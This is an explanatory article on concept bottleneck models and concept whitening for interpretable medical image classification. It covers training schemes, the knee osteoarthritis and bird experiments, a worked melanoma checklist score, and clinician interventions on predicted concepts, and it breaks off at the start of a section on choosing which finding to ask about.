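# Concept bottleneck models and concept whitening in medical image classification

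## Concepts, image classifiers and two ways to explain them

Concept bottleneck models and concept whitening, both introduced in 2020, are methods for building image classifiers that specialists can question using the concepts of their own field. Both address a weakness of ordinary neural networks. Suppose a radiologist grades knee x-rays for osteoarthritis with the help of a classifier, which rates one knee as severely arthritic. She sees a shadow that could pass for a bone spur but looks to her like an artefact, and she wants to know whether the model would still rate the knee as severe if it had not detected a spur. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a question of this kind and argues that the usual classifier gives her no way to ask it. The network computes a grade directly from the pixels and has no internal number for "bone spur" that she could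 read or change.

In this field, a *concept* is a property of an image that a human expert can name and check, such as a bone spur. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a list of concepts from the image, then computes the diagnosis from that list alone. Concept whitening (CW) replaces one layer of the network with a layer whose chosen axes line up with named concepts. This shows how strongly the network responds to each concept at that layer, without requiring the diagnosis to be computed from a concept list.

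### From pixels to a label

Most classifiers in this literature contain a convolutional neural network. An x-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say three pixels by three, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies each of the nine values underneath by a weight and adds the products. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a dark-to-bright edge does so anywhere in the image. The output is a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and produces one map, or channel, for each. A simple non-linear step follows, commonly setting negative values to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps.

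Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* how stacked layers turn raw intensities into increasingly complex patterns. They add that convolution favours nearby features, so it may capture relations between distant parts of the body poorly.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image. In a layer with 512 channels, averaging each channel to a single value turns the image into 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights to make the final label correct, but nobody chooses what each axis means, so a concept such as "bone spur" may be spread over hundreds of channels.

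There is often a batch normalisation layer between the convolutions. For each channel, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of training images and divides by the standard deviation, so that the channel has mean zero and variance one. Two learned numbers per channel then rescale and shift the result. This makes training more stable but does not remove correlation between channels, so two channels that rose and fell together before the step still do so afterwards. Concept whitening replaces this layer and also removes the correlation.

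At the end of the network stands a linear layer, which multiplies every activation by a weight and adds a constant:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

For a yes-or-no question, the score is a logit, which can be any real number. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Linear layers are the easiest part of a network to interpret because each input contributes its weight times its value, but in an ordinary classifier those inputs have no names.

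Turning a probability into a diagnosis requires a cut-off, and accuracy depends on where it is set. Diagnostic studies therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless moles score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible melanoma–mole pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that the probabilities are right.

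Borra and colleagues cite a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When models trained on images from one scanner manufacturer or protocol were tested on images from another, their AUROC fell by 0.05 on average. Drops like this are one reason clinicians ask for explanations. A network can reach the right label by relying on an artefact or a habit of one hospital, and clinicians cannot tell this from the label alone.

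### Explaining a network after training

The most common way to explain an image classifier is to study the trained network without changing it. The network is a black-box model, which goes directly from image to label with no named step in between. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its importance for the label. In the basic version, importance is the gradient, which is how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

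Heat maps often highlight edges whatever the class, so several different labels can receive nearly the same picture as their explanation, as *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) points out. Even a map without this fault would not show which concept the network used. If it highlights the border of a suspected melanoma, the network may have responded to irregular streaks, an abrupt change of colour, general raggedness or a hair crossing the edge, all of which would look the same on the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the missing information as whether a given concept mattered and whether it mattered more than another.

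To fit a linear probe, the analyst freezes the network and trains a linear layer to predict a concept from the activations of one layer. If the probe predicts well, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the concept, though the network may not use it to predict the label. If the probe predicts badly, the concept may be absent, or it may be encoded in a form that a linear layer can't recover. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to a standard knee x-ray network. The probes predicted the radiologists' concept scores less accurately than networks that had learned the concepts as a bottleneck, with a root mean square error of 0.680 against 0.53 to 0.54.

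Concept activation vectors (CAVs), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, connect the concept to the label. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The analyst collects images that show the concept, for instance x-rays with bone spurs, and a comparison set without it.
2. She runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations at one layer, which gives two clouds of points.
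3. She fits a linear classifier that separates the clouds. The CAV is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the side where the concept is present.
4. For each image of the class in question, she computes whether a small step along the CAV would raise the class logit.

The method, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), scores a concept by the share of a class's images in which slightly more of the concept would raise the class's logit. A score of 0.9 for "bone spur" and "severe arthritis" would mean that slightly more "bone spur" raises the logit in 90% of the images of severely arthritic knees. TCAV is convenient because nobody has to know the concepts when the network is trained. A clinician can think of a new one years later and test it with a folder of examples.

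Chen and colleagues object that all this relies on a geometry that nobody built into the network. If the activations all lie far from the origin, vectors from the origin towards quite different concepts point in almost the same direction. Unrelated concepts can also look alike if the activations are spread mostly along one direction. A CAV from a classifier with a constant term seems to avoid the first problem, since shifting all the activations moves the boundary without turning it. But it still assumes that images with the concept lie together on one side of a flat boundary. If they don't, the fitting step still returns a vector labelled with the concept's name.

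TCAV also has a practical limit. It could show the radiologist that spurs generally push this network towards "severe", but it gives her no simple way to remove the spur from this one knee and see what grade results.

### Building the names in

Borra and colleagues reserve *interpretability* for models that are transparent by design and *explainability* for techniques applied afterwards. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction, but many authors use the two words interchangeably. Borra and colleagues also repeat the common warning that transparent models, such as linear models and decision trees, often lack the capacity needed for high-dimensional images.

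Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to get round that warning by splitting the model into two parts. A deep network, the concept predictor *g*, maps the image to concept values. A second and usually much simpler part, the task head *f*, maps those values to the diagnosis, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)) for an image *x*. This leaves the capacity in *g* and keeps *f* readable. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of black-box networks on knee x-rays and bird photographs, which suggests that the accuracy lost to transparency depends on the task and on how much of it the concepts cover. But only the step from concepts to diagnosis is transparent. How *g* arrived at its value for a spur is as obscure as anything in a standard network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective interpretability.

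Concept whitening explains less than a concept bottleneck but has lighter data requirements. Chen and colleagues count it among the readable designs because it shapes the layer during training, but they concede that it only partly explains the network's computation. The original bottleneck needs training images labelled with both concepts and a diagnosis, whereas whitening can take its concepts from a separate set of example images without diagnoses.

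### Vocabularies that medicine already has

Both methods need a list of concepts, and for many kinds of medical image, clinicians wrote one long before anyone used it with a neural network.

Dermatologists use a seven-point checklist for melanoma when they examine a mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives a version in which three major criteria earn 2 points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical vascular pattern. Four minor criteria earn 1 point each: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular pigmentation and regression structures (areas where the lesion appears to have receded). A lesion that scores 3 or more counts as a suspected melanoma. For example, a lesion with a blue-white veil and regression structures scores 3. If a colleague then shows that the veil was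 a reflection, the score drops to 1 and the lesion is no longer suspected to be melanoma.

This is a linear layer with a threshold, written by hand. Seven yes-or-no inputs go in, with weights of 2 and 1, and every step is open to dispute. (A different "revised seven-point checklist", which *Melanoma Skin Cancer* reproduces, has the same weights and the same threshold but scores signs such as change in size, itch and bleeding. A camera can't see an itch.)

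The Kellgren-Lawrence grade is used for knee osteoarthritis. The descriptions below follow *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*. Osteophytes are bone spurs, and sclerosis is a hardening of the bone that shows up white on X-rays.

| Grade | Osteophytes | Joint space narrowing | Sclerosis | Deformed bone ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
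| 0, normal | none | none | none | none |
| 1, doubtful | possible | doubtful | – | – |
| 2, mild | clear | possible | – | – |
| 3, moderate | moderate | definite | some | possible |
| 4, severe | extensive | pronounced | severe | definite |

On a strict reading of this table, the answer to the radiologist's question is that the grade should fall if the only spur turns out to be an artefact, because grade 4 requires extensive osteophytes. A model whose output did not change would not be grading by the scale.

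Human graders do not agree perfectly either. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the system in 1957 from a study of rheumatism among coal miners in northwest England. *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis* gives the correlation between their observers at the main knee joint as 0.83, which is good agreement, but a network trained on one reader's labels will still learn some judgements that another reader would have made differently.

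Breast radiologists use BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. On ultrasound, they describe a mass using fixed terms for its shape, orientation, margin and several other features, then assign an assessment category from 0 to 6, in which 2 means benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of malignancy. Unlike the melanoma checklist, BI-RADS has no table of points, so radiologists use their judgement to choose a category from the descriptors. A bottleneck model for breast lesions can therefore take its concepts from BI-RADS but has to learn its task head from data.

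### From attribute classifiers to a crowded field

The idea of predicting named properties first predates the dominance of deep learning. Koh and colleagues trace it to two systems from 2009, one by Kumar and colleagues for recognising faces and one by Lampert and colleagues for identifying animals. An animal classifier of this kind predicts attributes, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and then looks for the animal whose list of attributes matches. It can recognise a species without having seen training pictures of it, provided someone supplies the list. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook these systems in accuracy, which led to a belief that naming the intermediate steps must reduce performance. Attributes remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce.

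A prominent counterexample from medicine showed that a system with a readable intermediate stage could reach expert-level results. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, split the reading of three-dimensional eye scans between two networks. One network turns the noisy scan into maps of the tissues. The other reads only those maps and produces a diagnosis and a referral recommendation, from urgent down to observation. The system came from Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google's DeepMind. According to an editorial, *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, its recommendations for more than 50 eye conditions matched or exceeded those of clinical experts. De Fauw and colleagues add that the split lets the system transfer much more quickly to a new type of scanner. A tissue map is more detailed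 than a list of findings, but a doctor cannot correct it by ticking a box.

Two years later Koh and colleagues gave the bottleneck its general form, and Chen and colleagues published concept whitening. Knab and colleagues, whose survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026, chart the CBM papers they reviewed by year, with 2 in 2020, 2 in 2021, 6 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Their table of the same works nearly matches the chart, listing 49 papers for 2025 and five more from early 2026. The survey counts only the papers it categorises, so the true output is probably larger, but the growth is clear, with 83 of the 104 papers in the chart dating from 2024 or 2025.

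More than 80 per cent of the surveyed papers work only on images, and medical images are a specialised part of that majority. Concept whitening does not appear in the table, so the growth is in concept bottleneck models. According to Knab and colleagues, studies with human users are still scarce, and those that exist tend to measure whether people find the concept names meaningful, and seldom whether the names help them make better decisions.

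## How a concept bottleneck model is built and trained

A developer can turn almost any image classifier into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer and training each unit in it to predict one concept. Koh and colleagues described this method in 2020, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use it with few changes. For a knee x-ray network with ten concepts, the developer shrinks a layer near the end to ten units. One unit predicts the score for joint space narrowing on the inner side of the knee, another predicts the score for bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone, and so on. Everything after that layer uses only those ten scores.

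### One unit for each concept

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y), where x is an image, c is the list of k concept values that experts gave the image, and y is its label. The concept predictor *g* is the network up to and including the resized layer, and the task head *f* is the rest. The concept predictor maps the image to a list of predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the task head maps that list to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ).

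Experts have to supply concept values only for training. At test time the model needs nothing but the image.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. For a concept with a numerical score, the usual loss is the squared error. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If a bone spur is present, the loss is 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when the model gives it 0.1. A CBM has one loss for every concept, written L_C, and another for the label, written L_Y.

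The concept losses tie each unit to a named concept. Koh and colleagues compared their model with a black-box network that had a layer of the same width but no concept losses, so its units were not tied to particular findings. The head receives only the predicted concepts, so two x-rays with the same predicted concepts get the same grade, however different they look.

A concept loss trains a unit to predict its concept but does not penalize it for also encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the name is therefore an overstatement, since a unit could in the worst case encode the entire image and still satisfy its loss. A later section covers the consequences, known as leakage.

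### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ in what the head learns from and in whether the label can influence the concepts.

In *independent* training, the developer fits the two parts separately. With i running over the images and j over the concepts:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer trains the head on the experts' own concept values and connects it to *g* only afterwards. The head's inputs therefore change from expert values to predicted ones. An expert scores narrowing as 1 or 2, while *g* may output 1.4, and *g* makes mistakes that were not in the head's training data.

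*Sequential* training removes the mismatch. The developer trains *g* as before, freezes it, and then trains the head on its outputs:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

If *g* predicts hardening of the bone poorly, the head can now learn to give that prediction little weight and rely more on narrowing. The label still does not affect *g*.

*Joint* training fits everything at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

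In joint training, errors in the predicted label also change the concept predictor *g*, so the concept values can shift in whatever way makes the diagnosis more accurate. The positive weight λ sets how heavily the total loss penalizes shifts that make the concept values less accurate. With λ at 0.1, a change that adds 1 to the summed concept losses still lowers the total loss if it reduces the label loss by more than 0.1.

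As λ approaches 0, the concept losses vanish from the sum and joint training produces the ordinary black box. As λ grows without bound, the concept losses alone determine *g*, and the head adapts to its output, as in sequential training. Koh and colleagues tried several values and, among those that still gave good concept predictions, kept the one with the best label accuracy. They chose 1 for the knees and 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds in photographs. On the knees, a λ of 0.01 was too low to keep the units matched to their concepts.

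The formula adds up one loss for each concept, so the concepts' combined weight depends on their number as well as on λ. The bird task has 112 concepts, so at λ = 0.01 their combined weight is 1.12, about the same as the label's. The ten knee concepts have a combined weight of 10 at λ = 1.

No scheme is best for every purpose. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as giving the closest match between concepts and their human meaning, with some loss of accuracy, and sequential training as a compromise. Joint training had the lowest label error on the birds and tied with sequential training on the knees. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares all three schemes on photographs of industrial products and finds joint training only slightly better than independent training at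 identifying defective ones. When joint training improves accuracy, somebody has to check the source of the gain, which may be information outside the concepts.

### Passing logits or probabilities to the head

The knee concepts are scores, so the head can use the numbers from *g* directly. For yes-or-no concepts, the concept predictor first computes a logit for each concept, and the developer can give the head either that logit or the corresponding probability. Probabilities are the natural input after independent training, because the head learned from zeros and ones. For sequential and joint training on the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave the head logits.

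The choice between logits and probabilities matters because converting to a probability squeezes large values together. Logits of 3 and 6 become probabilities of 0.953 and 0.998, which are nearly the same input to the head. When Koh and colleagues retrained the joint bird model with probabilities, the share of photographs it misidentified rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the squeezing makes training harder. The logits may also have carried extra information about the species, which would help accuracy without improving the concepts.

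Probabilities are still common in later work, partly because a clinician can overwrite a probability with a 0 or 1. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues retrained knee models to use probabilities. They treated the grade as a set of categories and turned the ten scores into 40 yes-or-no concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same bird data, network type and linear head as the 2020 work, but converts the logits to probabilities before the linear head and sets λ to 1.

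### A worked melanoma score

To keep it short, this example uses only three of the seven criteria in the seven-point checklist for melanoma. The weights come from the checklist, not from training, and the concept values are invented. Suppose *g* takes an image of a lesion and returns a probability of 0.9 for an atypical pigment network, 0.2 for a blue-whitish veil and 0.7 for irregular streaks. The checklist's threshold of 3 points becomes an intercept of −3, so a lesion with exactly 3 points has a logit of 0 and a melanoma probability of 0.5.

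| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Intercept | – | – | −3.0 |
| Score (logit) | | | −0.1 |

The melanoma probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.48, just under the decision threshold. The pigment network contributes 1.8 of the 2.9 points, the streaks 0.7 and the veil 0.4. A dermatologist who doubts the result can start by checking the pigment network, because an error there would move the score most.

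The concepts in this example are *soft*, meaning that the head receives them as probabilities. It would receive *hard* concepts as yes or no values (1 or 0). If the model first rounded its three values to 1, 0 and 1, the score would be exactly 0, and the lesion would meet the checklist's threshold for suspicion. With soft concepts, the same predictions and weights don't meet that threshold, so the result depends on a design choice that a user might never hear about.

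Giving the head logits instead of probabilities would again change the interpretation. The three probabilities correspond to logits of about 2.2, −1.4 and 0.8. With the same weights, the veil would contribute −2.8 instead of 0.4, because a negative logit counts as evidence against melanoma, while a low probability only adds a little. The total would be about −0.5 and the melanoma probability 0.37. In practice, a head trained on logits would learn different weights, but its contributions would still have to be read this way.

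### What a linear head makes readable

With a linear head, a reader can inspect the whole step from concepts to diagnosis. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) compares the head's weights to the coefficients of a linear regression. In the melanoma example, changing the pigment network from absent to present adds 2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by e², or about 7.4. Streaks multiply the odds by about 2.7. These factors are the same for every lesion, whatever its other concepts are.

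This uniformity also means that a linear head cannot represent a rule such as "streaks matter only where the pigment network is atypical" unless somebody adds that combination as a concept. The head's weights also don't describe causes. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that predicts arthritis grade could give swelling a large weight because it is an excellent predictor, even if artificially producing swelling would not affect the joint. When two concepts usually occur together, training can divide the weight between them in several ways that predict about equally well, so a small weight does not necessarily mean that a finding is unimportant.

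A larger head is also harder to read. The linear head of the 2020 bird model has 22,400 weights, one for each combination of 112 attributes and 200 species. A reader can check the weights for a single species, but hardly all of them.

In the original knee model, Koh and colleagues predicted the grade from ten concepts with a small three-layer network instead of a linear head. Two of the layers were 50 units wide, so the network had more than 3,000 weights. A user can read the concept values, change one and see the new grade, but no single weight shows how much a bone spur counts. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a single linear layer, the errors on grades and concepts stayed similar, but correcting concepts by hand helped less.

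### The 2020 knee study

The knee x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects data on people who have osteoarthritis of the knee or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each consisting of one knee at one of five visits over four years. They assigned all of each patient's data to either the training, validation or test set. One person could contribute up to ten similar images, so testing a model on knees from its training patients would overstate its performance.

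Radiologists had given each x-ray a Kellgren-Lawrence grade and scored it for up to 18 more specific findings. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight findings that were absent in at least 95% of the training data, among them cysts and calcified cartilage. These had too few positive examples for the model to learn from, and including them made the predicted grades worse. The ten remaining concepts are joint space narrowing, scored on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and hardened bone, each scored on both sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone.

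The concept predictor was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs. Koh and colleagues trained its last 12 convolutional layers further on the knee images. They treated the grade and the concepts as numbers and measured the root mean square error (RMSE), for which lower is better. The table gives their results for the knee and bird images.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
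|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Black box with concepts as an extra target | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee data. The joint and sequential models had a lower error than the black box by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 3, too little to matter for one patient. The independent model also had a lower error than the black box, but its results varied too much between training runs for the difference to be meaningful. Removing the ten-unit layer from the black box barely changed its error (0.443), so the narrow layer did not put the black box at a disadvantage in the comparison.

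The small gain seems to come mostly from the radiologists' additional labels, which help a network with or without a bottleneck. The network in the last row of the table learned to predict the concepts as a side task but did not use them to predict the grade. It reached 0.425, about two thirds of the way from the black box to the best bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues rescaled every concept to a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicted the average score would have a concept error of about 1. The bottlenecks' error of 0.53 leaves roughly 28% of the variation between knees unexplained, and the linear probes' error of 0.68 leaves about 46%. Koh and colleagues fitted probes at several depths of the black box and reported the best. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.84 for the bottlenecks and 0.72 for that probe. The bottlenecks had the advantage that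 their convolutional layers could adapt to the concept labels. A probe can only reweight features that the network learned for another purpose, but anyone who wants to explain a finished black box faces the same limitation.

The task was easier than ordinary grading for two reasons. First, the Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed most of the detailed findings only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. Except for narrowing, the concept labels therefore depend partly on the grades, which probably strengthens their link. Second, with those zeros, the concepts could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

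That merger removed a difficult distinction. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), a newer system trained and tested on 8,260 x-rays from the same initiative, kept all five grades. Even its most accurate model correctly classified only 42% of grade 1 knees and classified another 35% as normal.

Irfan and colleagues' results also indicate how much a bottleneck depends on good concept labels. Their system measures joint space narrowing, grades spurs at four sites and detects hardened bone, then condenses these findings into 50 numbers. A classifier using only these numbers reached a weighted kappa of 0.63. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted form penalises large disagreements more.) When they added features taken directly from the image, kappa rose to 0.84. They attribute the gap to the limited summary and not to interpretability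 as such. That is plausible, because they had labels for the individual findings on only 400 to 500 images, and some of the detectors were poor. The hardened bone detector had an AUROC of 0.61, and the detector for spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone agreed with the experts at a kappa of just 0.10. Koh and colleagues, who found that a bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, could train on concept scores for 21,340 knees. A hospital with a few hundred annotated images cannot assume it would get the same result.

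### Where the bottleneck cost accuracy

The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The concept predictor was an Inception-v3, a larger convolutional network, and the concepts were yes-or-no attributes such as "black wings". Here the black box did better, getting the species wrong 17.5% of the time, against 19.9% for the joint bottleneck and about 24% for the other two bottlenecks. The joint model's error rate was also 3.7 percentage points higher than that of the network that learned the attributes as a side task, which had the same labels. The joint model did better than the black box once Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds.

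The knee concepts largely define a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, whereas the 112 bird attributes do not define a species, and a photograph contains many other clues that a bottleneck has to discard. The joint model's smaller loss is consistent with this explanation, since joint training lets the concept values encode some of those clues.

The attribute labels were also cruder. They came from crowdworkers without expert knowledge, who often disagreed, for instance over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote for each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes, even where sex or age changes the plumage or a branch hides the wing. So an attribute error of about 3% means that the model predicts what the species usually looks like, but does not establish that it detects what is visible in the photograph. Labels shared by a whole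 class would not be useful in medicine, because a clinician wants to know whether this particular knee has a spur.

### When concepts save data

The clearest advantage on the knee data was that the bottleneck needed fewer images. A sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the data, some 5,300 images instead of 21,340, performed about as well as the black box trained on all of it. The number of annotations did not fall, since each of those images needs ten concept scores and a grade, or about 59,000 values in total. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, because a new training image may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor who is already reading an image can add a few scores with little extra effort. There was no comparable reduction on the bird data, where the joint bottleneck did slightly better than the black box only when training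 photographs were scarce.

To find out when concepts should help, Koh and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve with algebra. An image is a list of d normally distributed numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The black box is one linear regression from image to label. The independent bottleneck consists of two, from image to concepts and from concepts to label, each fitted on its own set of n examples. Excess error means the mean squared error beyond that of the best possible prediction from the image. As n grows towards infinity, the two excess errors satisfy:

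(excess error of bottleneck) / (excess error of black box) ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The bound follows from counting weights. The black box estimates d weights under both label and concept noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck, label noise affects only the k weights of the head, and only concept noise affects the step from image to concepts, so the excess error is at most about (kσ_Y² + dσ_C²)/n. The ratio of the two expressions gives the bound.

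Concepts reduce the amount of data needed when there are far fewer concepts than image features and the concept values are less noisy than the label. With 512 image features, 10 concepts and equal noise in both, the bound is 0.51, so a model with a bottleneck has at most about half the excess error of a model without one. If the label noise has nine times the variance of the concept noise, the bound falls to 0.12. If the concept noise has nine times the variance of the label noise, the bound is 0.90 and little of the benefit remains.

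The bound relies on strong assumptions. All relations are linear, the number of examples is very large, and the model is *well specified*, meaning that the label depends on the image only through the listed concepts. If there are also no more concepts than image features, the bound never exceeds 1, so the bottleneck cannot perform worse than the standard model. It did perform worse on the bird images. Missing concepts may explain this, but the formula has no term for them.

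It also does not fully explain the knee results. Two radiologists graded every knee, and a third settled certain disagreements, but a single reader scored all the concepts except narrowing. The concept labels were therefore not obviously less noisy than the grades, although σ_Y² also includes variation in grade that the concepts do not explain.

Hayashi and Sawada later derived an exact result for joint training, again for a linear network with many examples, but using Bayesian inference instead of least squares. With N inputs, K concepts, M outputs and n training examples, the expected error is approximately (M + N)K / 2n. For 512 inputs, 10 concepts and one label, this is 2,565/n, compared with 256/n for an ordinary linear network that predicts only the label. The bottleneck's error is about ten times larger mostly because it includes mistakes on the ten concepts, which account for 2,560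 of the 2,565. The head contributes the remaining 5. The result therefore does not contradict the 2020 bound, which concerns only the label.

In a follow-up paper, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, Hayashi and Sawada (2024) proved that generalization error falls if the developer ties only some of the units to concepts and leaves the others free. Experts then have fewer concepts to annotate, but the diagnosis again depends partly on units with no assigned concept.

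## Correcting a concept and watching the diagnosis change

A dermatologist may disagree with one of the inputs to the melanoma score worked out above. The model gave the blue-whitish veil a probability of 0.2, but she can see a veil. She replaces the 0.2 with a 1 and reruns the task head. The veil's contribution rises from 0.4 to 2, which raises the score from −0.1 to 1.5 and the melanoma probability from 0.48 to about 0.82.

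In an *intervention*, the user replaces one or more predicted concept values and recomputes the label. If S is the set of corrected concepts, the new prediction is f(c_S, ĉ_rest), where c_S holds the user's values and ĉ_rest holds the model's values for the other concepts.

### A change to the model, not to the patient

Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes only a number inside the model, not the patient's condition. A user who removes the narrowing in the model and gets a lower grade can say that "without the narrowing, the model would have given this knee a lower grade". She cannot conclude that widening the joint space would cure the arthritis. In the swelling example, correcting a wrong value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate even though swelling does not cause the disease.

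An intervention also holds the other concept values fixed, but findings in real patients tend to occur together. A knee with extensive spurs and no narrowing may be rare. The head will still grade it, but will have trained on few similar examples.

Some models predict concepts but do not allow interventions. If a network learns to detect spurs only as a side task, overwriting its spur score leaves the grade unchanged. If the model has a side channel from image to label, overwriting the score does affect the grade, but the side channel may still carry evidence of a spur that the user has just marked as absent.

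With soft concepts, even agreeing with the model can change the result. Suppose the dermatologist confirms the atypical pigment network by replacing its predicted value of 0.9 with 1. The score rises from −0.1 to 0.1 and the melanoma probability rises from 0.48 to 0.52, crossing the threshold even though she found no mistake.

### Correcting the knee models

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on their knee models using a program, which they call an oracle, instead of a radiologist. The program replaced the predicted score for a concept with the recorded one. They used validation images to fix the order of the concepts in advance, so the program corrected the same concept first on every knee. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

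The independently trained model did slightly worse than the other two before any correction, but it had the lowest error once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. Its head had been trained on recorded scores, which are what the oracle supplies, whereas the other two heads had been trained on predicted scores.

Correcting the concept values made the grades of the joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, because its units did not match their concepts well. Corrections also helped the linear head, which is easier to interpret, less than the three-layer head. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, but the reason may be that a Kellgren-Lawrence grade depends on combinations of findings, which a linear head cannot represent.

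The oracle probably had an unfair advantage on this dataset because many of its "true" scores are zeros filled in for people with low grades. Substituting one of these zeros also reveals information about the grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, since most of the substituted scores came from one reader while the grades reflect a consensus. They say that showing this would require careful human studies.

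### When the head expects logits

Correcting a yes-or-no concept is awkward if the head takes logits, because "present" means a probability of 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues instead set a present concept to the 95th percentile of the logits that the concept predictor produced for that concept across the training data, and an absent concept to the 5th. For example, if 95% of the veil logits lie below 2.5, the head receives 2.5 for a confirmed veil.

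The choice of percentile is arbitrary. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that the model's own logit may already be more extreme than the percentile. If the model gave this lesion a veil logit of 4, the dermatologist would lower it to 2.5 by confirming the veil, and so weaken the evidence they meant to support.

On the bird photographs, where the sequential and joint models used this workaround, corrections helped them less than they helped the independent model. The joint model that passed probabilities to its head benefited more from corrections but was less accurate without them. A developer therefore has to decide whether users will correct the model often enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

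### Choosing which finding to ask about

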